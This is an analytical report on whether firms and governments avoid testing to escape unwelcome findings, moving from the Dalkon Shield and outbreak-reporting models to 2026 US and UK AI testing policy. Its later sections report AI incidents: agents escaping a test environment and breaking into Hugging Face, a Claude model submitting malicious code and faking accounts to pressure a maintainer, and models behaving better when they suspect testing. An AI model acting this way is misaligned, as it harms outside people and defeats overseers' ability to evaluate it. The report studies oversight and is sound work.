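In the 1970s, the A.H. Robins Company sold the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that doctors placed in the womb. Wagner quotes several memos by Robins staff. One director wrote that the company lacked adequate animal data on the device's long-term safety. Another warned that nobody had formally tested the stability of its string. The project's coordinator pointed out that Robins had been selling the device for almost three years and that it was about time to collect data on the effect of conditions inside the womb.

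So people at Robins knew that they lacked information about the Shield. A California appeal court later found substantial evidence that the company had consciously decided not to test the device, either before or during its sale. According to one of the lawyers who sued Robins, the defence lawyers then withheld the information they had gathered from company officials, so that the officials could testify to having no medical evidence that the Shield was more harmful than similar devices.

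Robins also withheld bad results. Eight months after sales began, it started a two-year study on baboons. One of eight animals died, and three of ten suffered a perforated uterus, but Robins never gave the study to doctors. A Kansas court that awarded punitive damages cited evidence that the company had dropped or concealed studies when the results were unfavourable, and had sent hundreds of documents to be burned.

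The Dalkon Shield was therefore a case of both ignorance and concealment. The best-known tobacco and asbestos documents are mainly evidence of concealment, since those companies had research pointing to the danger. Robins's motive for not testing is also hard to establish, because no one in the memos Wagner quotes gives fear of lawsuits as the reason. There is better evidence that the company wanted to avoid regulators. It apparently did not disclose the device's copper content, to keep the Food and Drug Administration from treating it as a drug.

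Wagner's account of tampons and toxic shock syndrome involves less concealment. Between 1975 and 1980, Johnson & Johnson received 150 complaints of the more serious kind about its tampons. By the time of a later trial, it still had not studied whether tampons were linked to vaginal infections. When the government's Center for Disease Control investigated the outbreak in 1980, its second study took three to four weeks to identify the cause, a bacterium that thrived when some women used tampons. A large company evidently had the means to do this research, but that doesn't explain why Johnson & Johnson hadn't done it.

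### Other reasons for the missing research

Companies would probably leave many chemicals untested even if nobody could sue them. Lin (2010), in *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, thinks liability law makes the problem worse, but points out that thorough testing is expensive and hard to profit from. By the mid-1990s, testing one chemical for cancer cost $2 million to $4 million. Buyers tend to assume that products are safe, so they won't pay extra for one that has passed a test, and competitors selling the same chemical can use the results for free.

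Data may also be missing from the public record because a company hasn't released them. Lin cites a 1998 EPA study of about 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in large volumes. It found no public toxicity information for nearly half of them, and a full set of basic data for only 7%. The manufacturers' trade association put the share with a full set at 47%. If the two figures are comparable, companies had many results that the public couldn't see.

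Wagner compared research and lawsuits in a sample of 43 chemicals. Chemicals with more epidemiological studies, which look for patterns of disease in groups of people, tended to have more published court opinions. The correlation was 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. Wagner reads this as evidence that research attracts lawsuits.

But lawsuits also attract research. The legal scholar Joseph Sanders, who studied the litigation over the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, observed that the large number of lawsuits drew in scientists, journals and funding. A chemical that injures many people also tends to prompt both studies and lawsuits, regardless of how the law affects a company's incentives. And long-term laboratory studies, which a manufacturer can run before anyone falls ill, showed no correlation with court cases.

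The Bendectin case suggests that companies have reason to fear false alarms. Lawsuits multiplied after a 1979 study suggested a possible link between the drug and birth defects. Scientists later increasingly thought the drug was at most a weak cause, but by then it had left the market. A company that is fairly sure its product is safe may still hesitate to commission a study that could wrongly suggest harm.

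Wagner admits that there is no way to prove that liability rules cause companies to avoid learning about hazards, and adds that nobody seemed to have measured their effect on testing for slow harms. In a 1988 survey of 250 companies, which is only indirect evidence, just 19% had made products safer in anticipation of liability, and 13% had redesigned them. Wagner notes that this could mean that companies don't respond much to liability, or that they have easier ways of avoiding it. The law probably gave companies one more reason not to do research that they already had little reason to do, but nobody has shown that it was the main reason.

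### From companies to states

A defence ministry has an even greater advantage over outsiders than a chemical company does, because a university can buy a solvent and test it but can't buy a classified AI model. Some of the harm would also be hard to trace. Allies would notice if a model steered a drone into a crowded market, even without seeing the ministry's test results, but if it slightly distorted intelligence reports for years, they might never connect the resulting mistakes with it. By Dana's reasoning, a ministry would have most to gain from ignorance about subtle misbehaviour.

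Wagner's distinction between the two kinds of doubt also applies to a ministry. It shouldn't be blamed for not knowing how a model would behave in a war that hasn't happened, because no test can settle that, but a six-week test might well reveal whether the model misleads its operators.

The biggest difference between companies and states is their exposure to courts. Opponents can sue a company and demand its files, which is how much of the evidence about Robins came out. A foreign government can seldom force a defence ministry into court, let alone make it hand over internal memos, so it has to rely on leaks and spies. Domestic courts and legislatures have more power, but the ministry can often plead national security. A state can therefore hide test results more easily than a company can, which gives it less reason to avoid testing.

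Ignorance also protects a state less than it protects a company. A court needs proof before it can award damages against a company, but a rival may assume the worst about a secret weapon without any proof. The users of a harmful cream are strangers to its maker, whereas the first people to suffer from a deceptive military model may be the ministry's own soldiers. The ministry would want to know about the fault for their sake, even if nobody could ever hold it responsible.

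The findings about insurance don't apply to states, which worry mainly about non-financial penalties such as a damaged alliance or a political scandal. Bajtelsmit and Thistle exclude such penalties because nobody can insure against them.

Testing before deployment may be riskier for a ministry than for a company. Dana's cosmetics firm can safely test its cream before launch, because it can cancel the product and owe nobody anything. If a ministry has a duty to report, it must tell its allies what it found even if it decides not to deploy the model, and members of parliament can still ask why it bought the model.

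## Have governments looked less for disease when reports brought sanctions?

A country that finds and reports an outbreak of infectious disease may get foreign doctors and vaccines, but it may also lose tourists and export markets. It can avoid those losses by keeping quiet, or by not looking hard enough to find the outbreak. Of the cases researchers have studied, this is the closest to a state deciding whether to test its own AI systems. There is fairly good evidence that countries report less when they stand to lose more by reporting, but the idea that they also look less comes mostly from theory.

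The International Health Regulations, a treaty revised in 2005, require most countries to build the capacity to detect dangerous outbreaks and to report them to the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. But as Lencucha and Bandara (2021) point out in *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, the WHO depends on governments to cooperate voluntarily. By 2018, governments had built only around 60 to 70% of the surveillance capacity in the treaty. Countries that do report outbreaks can lose substantial trade. After the swine flu outbreak of 2009, Mexico's exports of chilled and fresh pork to Japan fell by more than 60%. Lencucha and Bandara conclude that withholding information may sometimes be a rational response to risk.

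### A country, its trading partners and the WHO

Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, built a mathematical model of this decision. It has three players: a country that might have an outbreak, its trading partners, and the WHO. They move in this order:

1. The WHO may offer money for disease surveillance, and the country decides how much of its own to spend.
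2. An outbreak may start. The more the country has spent, the more likely it is to detect it.
3. If the country detects an outbreak, it decides whether to tell the WHO.
4. If it does, the WHO sends medical help, and the trading partners impose sanctions to keep the disease out.
5. The outbreak either dies down or grows into an epidemic. Medical help makes an epidemic less likely.

The trading partners can't see what the country found unless it tells them. The country reports an outbreak if

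S ≤ [p(0) − p(c)] × y

where S is the cost of the sanctions, y is the harm that an epidemic would do to the country, and p(0) and p(c) are the chances of an epidemic without and with medical help. In other words, the sanctions must cost the country no more than the harm that foreign help prevents.

Suppose an epidemic would cost a country $1 billion, and reporting an outbreak brings help that cuts the chance of an epidemic from 50% to 20%. That help is worth $300 million on average, so the country will report the outbreak if sanctions would cost $200 million and hide it if they would cost $350 million.

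The same comparison determines how hard the country looks, because it gains from detecting an outbreak only what it gains from reporting it. If sanctions cost $200 million, a detected outbreak is worth $100 million to the country. If outbreaks start in one year out of ten, perfect surveillance would be worth $10 million a year. Malani and Laxminarayan assume that each extra dollar of surveillance buys less detection than the one before. For example, detecting half of all outbreaks might cost $2.5 million a year, and detecting all of them $10 million. The country keeps spending until another dollar would bring in less than a dollar's worth of detection. With these invented numbers, its choices are:

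| Cost of sanctions | Net gain from a report | Share of outbreaks detected |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $200 million | 100% |
| $150 million | $150 million | 75% |
| $200 million | $100 million | 50% |
| $250 million | $50 million | 25% |
| $350 million | None | 0% |

Sanctions therefore reduce surveillance well before they are large enough to stop the country from reporting. With sanctions of $250 million, the country misses three out of four outbreaks but reports every one it detects, so nobody could accuse it of concealment.

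The value of foreign help matters as much as the sanctions. *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (2009), Laxminarayan and Malani's summary of their research for general readers, describes a second model in which countries look harder for diseases they can control. They are less likely to look for diseases that spread very fast or very slowly, because detecting those early helps them less.

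### What happens when the country can't hide its results

The last row of the table depends on the assumption that the country can do nothing about an outbreak without foreign help. In an earlier draft with the same title, Laxminarayan and Malani (2006) gave the country its own medical resources. Such a country may want to detect outbreaks it does not intend to report, because it can fight them quietly.

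Laxminarayan and Malani also consider how the WHO might pay for surveillance. If it simply gives a country money, the country mostly cuts its own surveillance spending by the same amount. The WHO could instead insist that its own doctors do the laboratory work. It would then see every result, so accepting the money would in effect commit a country to reporting. This is the closest the model comes to a reporting duty that a state can't evade, and they find that it generally makes secretive countries look for disease less.

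Suppose a country's own hospitals can cut the chance of an epidemic from 50% to 35%, and foreign help would cut it to 20%. Detecting an outbreak and hiding it saves the country $150 million on average. Reporting it saves $300 million but brings sanctions of $200 million, leaving $100 million. The country therefore hides the outbreaks it detects, and finds it worthwhile to detect 75% of all outbreaks. If the WHO could see every result, detecting an outbreak would be worth only $100 million to the country, and it would cut surveillance until it detected only 50%.

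The rest of the world would still be better informed, since it would hear about half the outbreaks instead of none. Foreign help would also reduce the average chance that an outbreak becomes an epidemic from about 39% to 35%. But if sanctions cost $250 million, the country would detect only 25% of outbreaks if the WHO were watching, and the chance of an epidemic would rise to 42.5%. Secrecy would then be safer, even for people abroad who never hear about the outbreaks. Laxminarayan and Malani could not say in general which effect is larger.

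The country could also refuse the WHO's money. With sanctions of $200 million, it would accept only if the WHO paid more than about $3.2 million a year. It would then stop spending its own money, and the laboratories would detect about 56% of outbreaks. Detection would rise above its old level only if the WHO paid more than the $5.6 million the country used to spend.

The same mechanism stopped the invented ministry from testing its AI model. The ministry had a single test to run or cancel, but disease surveillance is a matter of degree, so a country can weaken it without visibly deciding to stop.

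### Sanctions that come before any report

Trading partners may restrict trade without waiting for a report if they suspect that a country has an outbreak it hasn't detected or disclosed. Malani and Laxminarayan call these restrictions preemptive sanctions and find that they make countries more willing to report outbreaks.

A country won't report an outbreak if reporting brings $350 million in sanctions and foreign help worth only $300 million, while silence brings no sanctions. If its partners also impose restrictions costing it $100 million whenever it reports nothing, reporting costs only $250 million more than silence. That is less than the help is worth, so the country reports. It also has a reason to start looking for outbreaks again, and at the detection costs in the table, it would detect 25% of them instead of none. The drawback is that the restrictions also cost it $100 million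 in every year without an outbreak.

Buyers and governments often react this way. Malani and Laxminarayan list Vietnam's 2005 ban on poultry from 16 countries and a 20% fall in French poultry consumption in 2006, before anyone had found bird flu in France. They also include the 80% fall in American beef exports after mad cow disease was discovered in 2003, because no human had caught it. That example could equally support the opposite point, since the lost exports were a penalty for finding a sick cow from the perspective of an official deciding whether to test more cattle.

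A healthy country harmed by suspicion will want to prove that it is free of disease, but a clean report from its own laboratories may not convince anyone. According to the 2006 draft, a government can produce such a report by testing only people it knows to be uninfected. Laxminarayan and Malani suggest that the WHO could audit a country's negative results. Unraveling could then follow, with the safest countries inviting the auditors first, until only the riskiest refused.

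Punishing a country for an outbreak it failed to report would also help in theory. The WHO couldn't tell whether the country had hidden the outbreak or missed it, so it would have to punish the country in either case, and the country would look harder for disease. But the WHO would learn of the outbreak only once it had become an epidemic. By then the country would have lost so much that another penalty would add little, and other governments might not want to impose one.

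### More accurate tests and rumours

Malani and Laxminarayan warn that better diagnostic tests, for which public health agencies have high hopes, can lead countries to look for disease less and report it less. When positive results are more reliable, a reported outbreak is more likely to be real, so trading partners impose heavier sanctions. Partners also find silence more reassuring, so they relax their preemptive sanctions. Both changes make reporting less attractive compared with silence.

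Suppose foreign help is worth $300 million to a country with a real outbreak and nothing in a false alarm. If a third of positive results are false alarms, help is worth $200 million on average. Reporting a positive result costs the country $300 million in sanctions, and staying silent costs it $150 million. The extra cost of reporting is $150 million, less than the value of the help, so the country reports. Now suppose a perfect test replaces the old one. Help is worth the full $300 million, but partners raise their sanctions in proportion to the reliability of the report, to $450 million, and cut the penalty for silence to $50 million. Reporting now costs $400 million more than silence, which is more than the help is worth, so the country stops reporting. It then has no reason to keep looking for disease unless it can treat outbreaks by itself.

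Better tests won't always discourage countries from reporting outbreaks. The WHO would be willing to send more help, since it would waste less of it on false alarms. And if many countries stopped reporting, trading partners would be less likely to take a lack of reports as a sign that a country had no outbreak. In the 2007 model, better tests could either increase or decrease the effort to detect outbreaks, and the effect is negative only under extra assumptions about how quickly help and sanctions lose their effect as they increase. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011), the published version, concludes only that better detection may not promote disclosure.

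The WHO follows press reports and leaks about possible outbreaks, and critics complain that many are false. In the 2006 draft, Laxminarayan and Malani argue that false rumours are useful because they bring suspicion on healthy countries, which then have more reason to admit WHO auditors. If fewer rumours were false, healthy countries would feel less of this pressure. A report that confirmed a reliable rumour would also bring heavier sanctions than one that confirmed a doubtful rumour.

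In the introduction to the 2007 draft, they state that more specific rumours reduce surveillance. Their formal result is weaker. They could not determine the overall effect on surveillance, because a country that stays silent despite a reliable rumour will also suffer heavier sanctions, which gives it a reason to report. They do think that better rumours are less likely than better tests to discourage reporting. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Katz and colleagues, 2024), a review of earlier research, cites a study that fits this view, linking wider internet use and a freer press to faster reporting. But a free press may simply publish the news before the government can decide what to do.

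### What cholera cost Peru

Malani and Laxminarayan's main example of a costly report is Peru's report of the cholera epidemic that began there in January 1991. They write that neighbouring countries immediately banned Peruvian food, and that Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in illness and lost work.

*The Economic Impact of the Cholera Epidemic in Peru* (Suárez and Bradford, 1993), a report for the US Agency for International Development, gives much lower figures. Peru had earned about $3.2 billion a year from exports, and early estimates put the likely loss at close to $1 billion. By April 1991 the estimate was $240 million, and it later fell to $12.9 million. Suárez and Bradford attribute only $8.1 million of that to cholera, mostly for perishable goods that were in transit when the epidemic began. Exports of fish meal, the largest product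 at risk, rose substantially that year.

Tourism earnings fell by about $77 million, but Peru also had terrorism and an overvalued currency. Suárez and Bradford assume that cholera caused no more than a fifth of the fall, or $15.4 million. They estimate that lost exports and tourism together cost Peru $23.5 million in 1991, compared with $41.2 million for treating the sick. Their figures are rough, and another estimate they cite, which includes indirect costs, puts the losses from exports and tourism at about $175 million, still less than a quarter of $790 million.

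The losses were small partly because most of the bans were short or narrow. The European Community banned Peruvian food on 11 February but by 19 March had agreed to admit most products with an official certificate. The United States inspected Peruvian food more strictly but never banned it. According to Suárez and Bradford, the Andean countries lifted their restrictions on each other's products on 21 March, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported in late April that Ecuador and Colombia were still blocking Peruvian food.

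A government deciding whether to report can't know how long the bans will last. In February 1991, Peruvian officials had reason to fear losing almost a third of their country's export earnings, and other governments may since have heard the $790 million figure. An exaggerated fear of sanctions can discourage testing as much as an accurate one. Peru still reported 322,562 cases and 2,909 deaths in 1991, though it could hardly have hidden an epidemic of that size.

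### Meningitis reports in Africa

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) is the best test of the theory. It examines the numbers of meningitis cases that 54 African countries reported to the WHO between 1966 and 2002. During that time, reporting first became more damaging to these countries and then more rewarding.

In 1987, meningitis broke out during the Hajj, the yearly Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. From 1988, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, which many could not afford. Saudi officials did not enforce the rule strictly, but they reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where meningitis was common. A government that reported cases might therefore have made the journey harder for its pilgrims.

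After a large epidemic in 1996, the WHO helped set up a programme that supplied subsidised vaccine to countries with outbreaks. Countries now had something to gain from reporting, because to qualify they had to show that weekly cases in the affected districts had passed a set threshold.

Laxminarayan and colleagues tracked whether each country reported any meningitis each year. Before the Saudi rule, the share of countries reporting cases was almost steady. Relative to that trend, the share fell by about 5 percentage points a year from 1989 to 1995, then rose by about 6 points a year from 1997 to 2002, while the vaccine programme was running.

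To check whether something else, such as a budget crisis or new forms, had changed how African governments reported disease in general, the researchers looked at measles, which neither the Saudi rule nor the vaccine programme affected. Measles reporting showed no significant change in either period. When they compared meningitis reporting with measles reporting, the rise after 1996 was slightly larger, at 6.6 points a year. The earlier fall shrank to 3.4 points and was only weakly significant, so the evidence that the reward increased reporting is stronger than the evidence that the penalty reduced it.

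The number of countries reporting meningitis fell after 1988, but the total number of reported cases did not fall significantly. Laxminarayan and colleagues suggest that only countries with few cases stopped reporting. The fall in reporting came mainly from countries outside the meningitis belt, a group of 21 countries where most African meningitis has historically occurred. Countries outside the belt could plausibly claim to have no meningitis, but Saudi officials would not have believed that claim from a country with a long record of epidemics.

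Vaccination may also have worked, so that some countries really had no cases. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that reporting should then have fallen just as much in the countries with the most meningitis. This reply is not fully convincing, because they looked only at whether a country reported any cases. If vaccination had halved the disease everywhere, a country with two cases might have dropped to zero, while one with 2,000 would still have reported 1,000. But better vaccination can't explain why more countries reported meningitis after 1996, when vaccine became easier to get.

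The reward can't explain all of the later rise, because the WHO introduced a standard method of reporting meningitis along with the vaccine programme, and the method itself improved reporting. Laxminarayan and colleagues expected the new method to matter most inside the meningitis belt, but reporting rose more outside it, which suggests that the reward also had an effect. They warn that a study of this kind can't prove cause and effect.

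These data also can't show whether a country that reported no meningitis in 1992 had told its laboratories to stop testing for it or had positive results it didn't report. Countries may have looked harder for cases because of the vaccine programme, since a government had to count cases district by district to qualify for help. According to Laxminarayan and colleagues, the programme sped up improvements in surveillance. To measure changes in how hard countries looked, researchers would need to know how many patients each country tested, as well as how many cases it reported.

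### Late reports and missing figures

Research on reporting delays has the same limitation, because a late report can come from a government that found the outbreak early and withheld the news or from one that was slow to investigate. *Concealing Disease* uses data on outbreak reports from 1996 to 2014 to compare whether states reported late because they couldn't report sooner or because they didn't want to. Talwar and colleagues summarise research that supports the second explanation. Countries that were especially vulnerable to trade or travel barriers reported later, even after researchers accounted for differences in their capacity to detect outbreaks. Officials responsible for reporting outbreaks to the WHO also said that fear of damage to trade and tourism was an important obstacle.

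In the best-known case, SARS, the Chinese government already had information about the outbreak. Health authorities in Guangdong province told the national health ministry about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in November 2002, but China did not report the disease to the WHO until the following February. Some of the delay was bureaucratic. Lencucha and Bandara describe a report marked "top secret" that sat unopened for three days because nobody with the authority to open it was available.

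Tanzania in 2020 may seem a better example of a government that stopped looking for disease. It stopped releasing Covid-19 figures on 8 May, when the WHO had logged 509 cases there, according to Good Governance Africa's *Tanzania*. President John Magufuli had earlier attacked the tests, claiming that samples from a goat and a papaya had come back positive. The government suspended the head of the national laboratory the next day, SABC News reported. DW reported that the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention found no fault with the country's testing procedure.

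Officials who saw this happen to the laboratory's director had good reason not to look for more cases. But Magufuli gave a different motive, saying that publishing the figures caused needless panic, as Global Voices' *In Tanzania, full-throttle COVID-19 denial leaves citizens without access to public health* (2021) also recounts. Avoiding panic at home is a motive for withholding results, but it doesn't establish that the government cut testing to avoid foreign sanctions.

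### How an outbreak differs from a faulty AI model

A country that ignores a serious outbreak can't expect to stay unaware of it for long, because patients fill its hospitals whether or not anyone tests them. A fault in a classified AI model may stay hidden for years, so a defence ministry that doesn't look for it has a better chance of never having to deal with it. The ministry also has less to gain from reporting, since African governments could get vaccine in return for their meningitis figures, but there is no obvious equivalent for a ministry that reports a deceptive AI model.

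A ministry can often fix its AI model without outside help, much as a country with good hospitals can treat an outbreak without telling other countries. In Laxminarayan and Malani's model of disease reporting, such a country looks hard for outbreaks while it can keep the results secret, and looks less once it can't.

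## How do governments and AI companies handle unwelcome test results now?

During 2026, the American government published less about its AI tests and took more control over who saw the results, but there is little sign that it ran fewer tests. The disease models would predict this behavior from a country that can hide an outbreak and treat it at home. No known document or news report shows any government declining an AI test to avoid knowing the result. Such a decision would be hard to detect, because a cancelled test produces no result that could leak, and the only evidence would be, at most, a memo or a witness.

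### How results get out

A government that tests an AI model creates records, and in the United States anyone can request an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. At the start of August 2026, the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before companies release them. It described the framework only in general terms and didn't disclose which companies were taking part or what law authorised it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the documents on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In the group's account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) objects that officials are choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress or the public.

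In September the group narrowed its request to four things, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists as the text of the framework, the legal authority for it, the names of the "trusted partners" who get early access to new models, and the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House, replied that it had found 30 records and would release none of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

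The government had to list the 60 pages it was withholding: the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft of an executive order, and 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model. Its reasons for withholding them varied by record and included national security, confidential business information and the secrecy of advice to the president. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on those reasons by early November.

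None of the 30 records appears to be a test result. Protect Democracy had asked only for the rules of testing, and the government refused to release even those. If the courts accept the refusal, officials will presumably expect that they can withhold test results too. If a judge orders the release of the framework, agencies may become more careful about what they write down.

Members of Congress can also ask for documents, but the executive branch may ignore them. The Commerce Department runs the government's AI testing centre. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complains that the department has not produced a single document or formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. Her complaint covers the department's work in general, not AI tests in particular.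 Lofgren's party was in the minority and couldn't force the department to hand over documents without the majority's help, so her requests were easier to ignore than a committee chair's subpoena would be.

Companies have more to fear from such demands. In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it didn't need a new AI law.

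As with Wagner's chemical manufacturers, a company that kept careful records now has more to hand over than one that kept none. But ignorance is a poor defence against this agency, which has long expected companies to have a reasonable basis for what they tell customers. A company could be in trouble just for calling its model safe without checking. There is no public evidence that either company has tested less because of the subpoenas.

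People who know about a result can also leak it. Much of what the public knows about the American testing centre comes from leaks. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, two former officials described the centre's new relationship with the White House. They spoke anonymously because they feared repercussions for people who still worked there. Their account covered how the government was running the centre but not what its tests had found.

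Employees of AI companies face similar risks. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The three dispute the company's account and fear that its messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI denies firing them for raising safety concerns. Even if its denial is true, its other employees may now hesitate to speak to an evaluator.

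Outside evaluators can contradict a company in public, but they often need its cooperation to learn anything. METR used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's progress was speeding up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

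OpenAI imposed tighter limits on outside investigators after its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside investigation was carried out by three researchers, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, they couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove anything from their report that wasn't already public.

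### Less publication at the American testing centre

The centre that the two former officials described is a small unit that evaluates advanced AI models. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its work seemed to be expanding in early May 2026, when Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month, the Commerce Department deleted the section of its website about these agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

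In June, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described this as a pause while officials put the president's latest executive order on AI into effect. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, noted that the news set off a debate about how to balance innovation with national security. A security motive is plausible, because a report that a model is unusually good at breaking into networks also shows criminals and rival states which model to steal. But withholding the reviews would also protect American companies from bad publicity, and the leaks don't show which motive mattered more.

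The centre kept testing after the order stopped it from publishing. In July, it and Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026) quoted their finding that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. At least one adverse result therefore became public after the order.

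The government seems to have withheld some bad news about Chinese models as well as about American companies. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to complain that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had stopped publishing what it knew about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). In June, a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) had praised the centre for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones.

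A government that wanted only to protect its own companies would have kept that publicity, so the missing results look more like the effect of a blanket rule, or of confusion at an agency with no permanent head. The centre may also have stopped testing for propaganda. Khanna assumed it still had such results and was withholding them, but outsiders can't check.

In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. By November, the government had asked the centre's officials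 to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's sources.

Critics worry that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. That closeness could also lower the quality of the tests, even if their number stays the same. Staff may choose easier tests to avoid embarrassing their boss with a bad result, and nobody outside would notice once the reports are secret.

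The centre's small budget is a better reason to suspect that the United States tests less than it could. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. According to Transformer, this was partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The next director resigned after a few months.

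An agency this short of people and money will miss faults. That is inability rather than strategic ignorance, unless the government keeps the agency small so that it won't find anything, and nobody has produced evidence of that. OpenAI, which itself risks a bad result, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News.

### Testing before the British do

A government can also lose control of a test result when another government runs the test. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The Office of the National Cyber Director had reportedly asked both companies not to share the new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report for this request. In that report, a senior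 American official gave the reason as "they're American companies" and said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

The request made American tests a condition of British ones, so it suits a government that wants to hear a result first and decide who else hears it, not one that would prefer not to know. It may still have reduced the total amount of testing. If the models went on sale before the British institute could examine them, they missed a check by a much better-funded tester that neither the companies nor their government controlled. There is no public information on how thorough the American tests were, so outsiders can't tell how much they made up for a missed British one.

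On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give the institute early access to their models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a sign of a softer stance on international AI safety efforts. Neither the president's representatives nor the two companies had commented. It is unclear how many British tests the policy prevented, because the official had said it applied to every new frontier model, while the press named only a few.

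### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation from 94 to about 45, James O'Donnell reported in MIT Technology Review (*The Pentagon is gutting the team that tests AI and weapons systems*, 2025). Congress created the office in 1983, after complaints that the military was buying weapons that didn't work as advertised, to oversee how the armed services test major weapons under realistic conditions. Some of the weapons whose testing it oversees use AI. Its director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary.

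In his memo, Hegseth justified the cuts on grounds of efficiency. He cited an internal review that found redundant and non-essential work at the office was slowing the delivery of weapons to soldiers, and he said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. CNN reported that they came after the office had made plans to oversee the testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile shield.

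Unlike the order to the AI testing centre, this reduced testing, or at least the independent checking of it, because the army, navy and air force still run their own tests. It also weakened an office that has to report its findings to Congress. A government might do this to get fewer unwelcome results, or because it sincerely thought the office was slow and expensive.

Of the cases here, this one comes closest to strategic ignorance, but it is not an example of a state declining an AI test to avoid knowing the result. The office dealt mostly with missiles, ships and aircraft, and nobody has shown that Hegseth was worried about what it might find in an AI model. Efficiency would be a less convincing explanation if the Pentagon had mainly cut tests whose results go to Congress and kept equally expensive tests whose results stay inside the Pentagon.

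### A government that published its own bad news

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access and with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In October, the institute published an account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), where it said no harm had resulted.

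It had also replayed the scenario to learn more about the model's behaviour. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't reduce the rate of attacks, although when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they were also more likely to say they were being tested, so their better behaviour may be partly a response to the test.

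The institute had reason to be embarrassed, because its own test had exposed a stranger to an attack. It responded by testing further and publishing the results, so governments don't always hide news that makes them look bad. The case is weaker evidence of how a defence ministry would handle bad news about its own model. The worst of the news was about a product of Anthropic, an American company, which itself called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The project's maintainer had presumably seen the malicious code too, so the institute couldn't count on the incident staying secret. If Britain published a similar account of a model that its own armed forces relied on, that would be stronger evidence.

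### Leaving the tests to companies

A government that leaves testing to companies and does not ask for the results can stay ignorant without refusing any test. The public then cannot get the results through a Freedom of Information Act request, because the Act covers only records that an agency has created or obtained.

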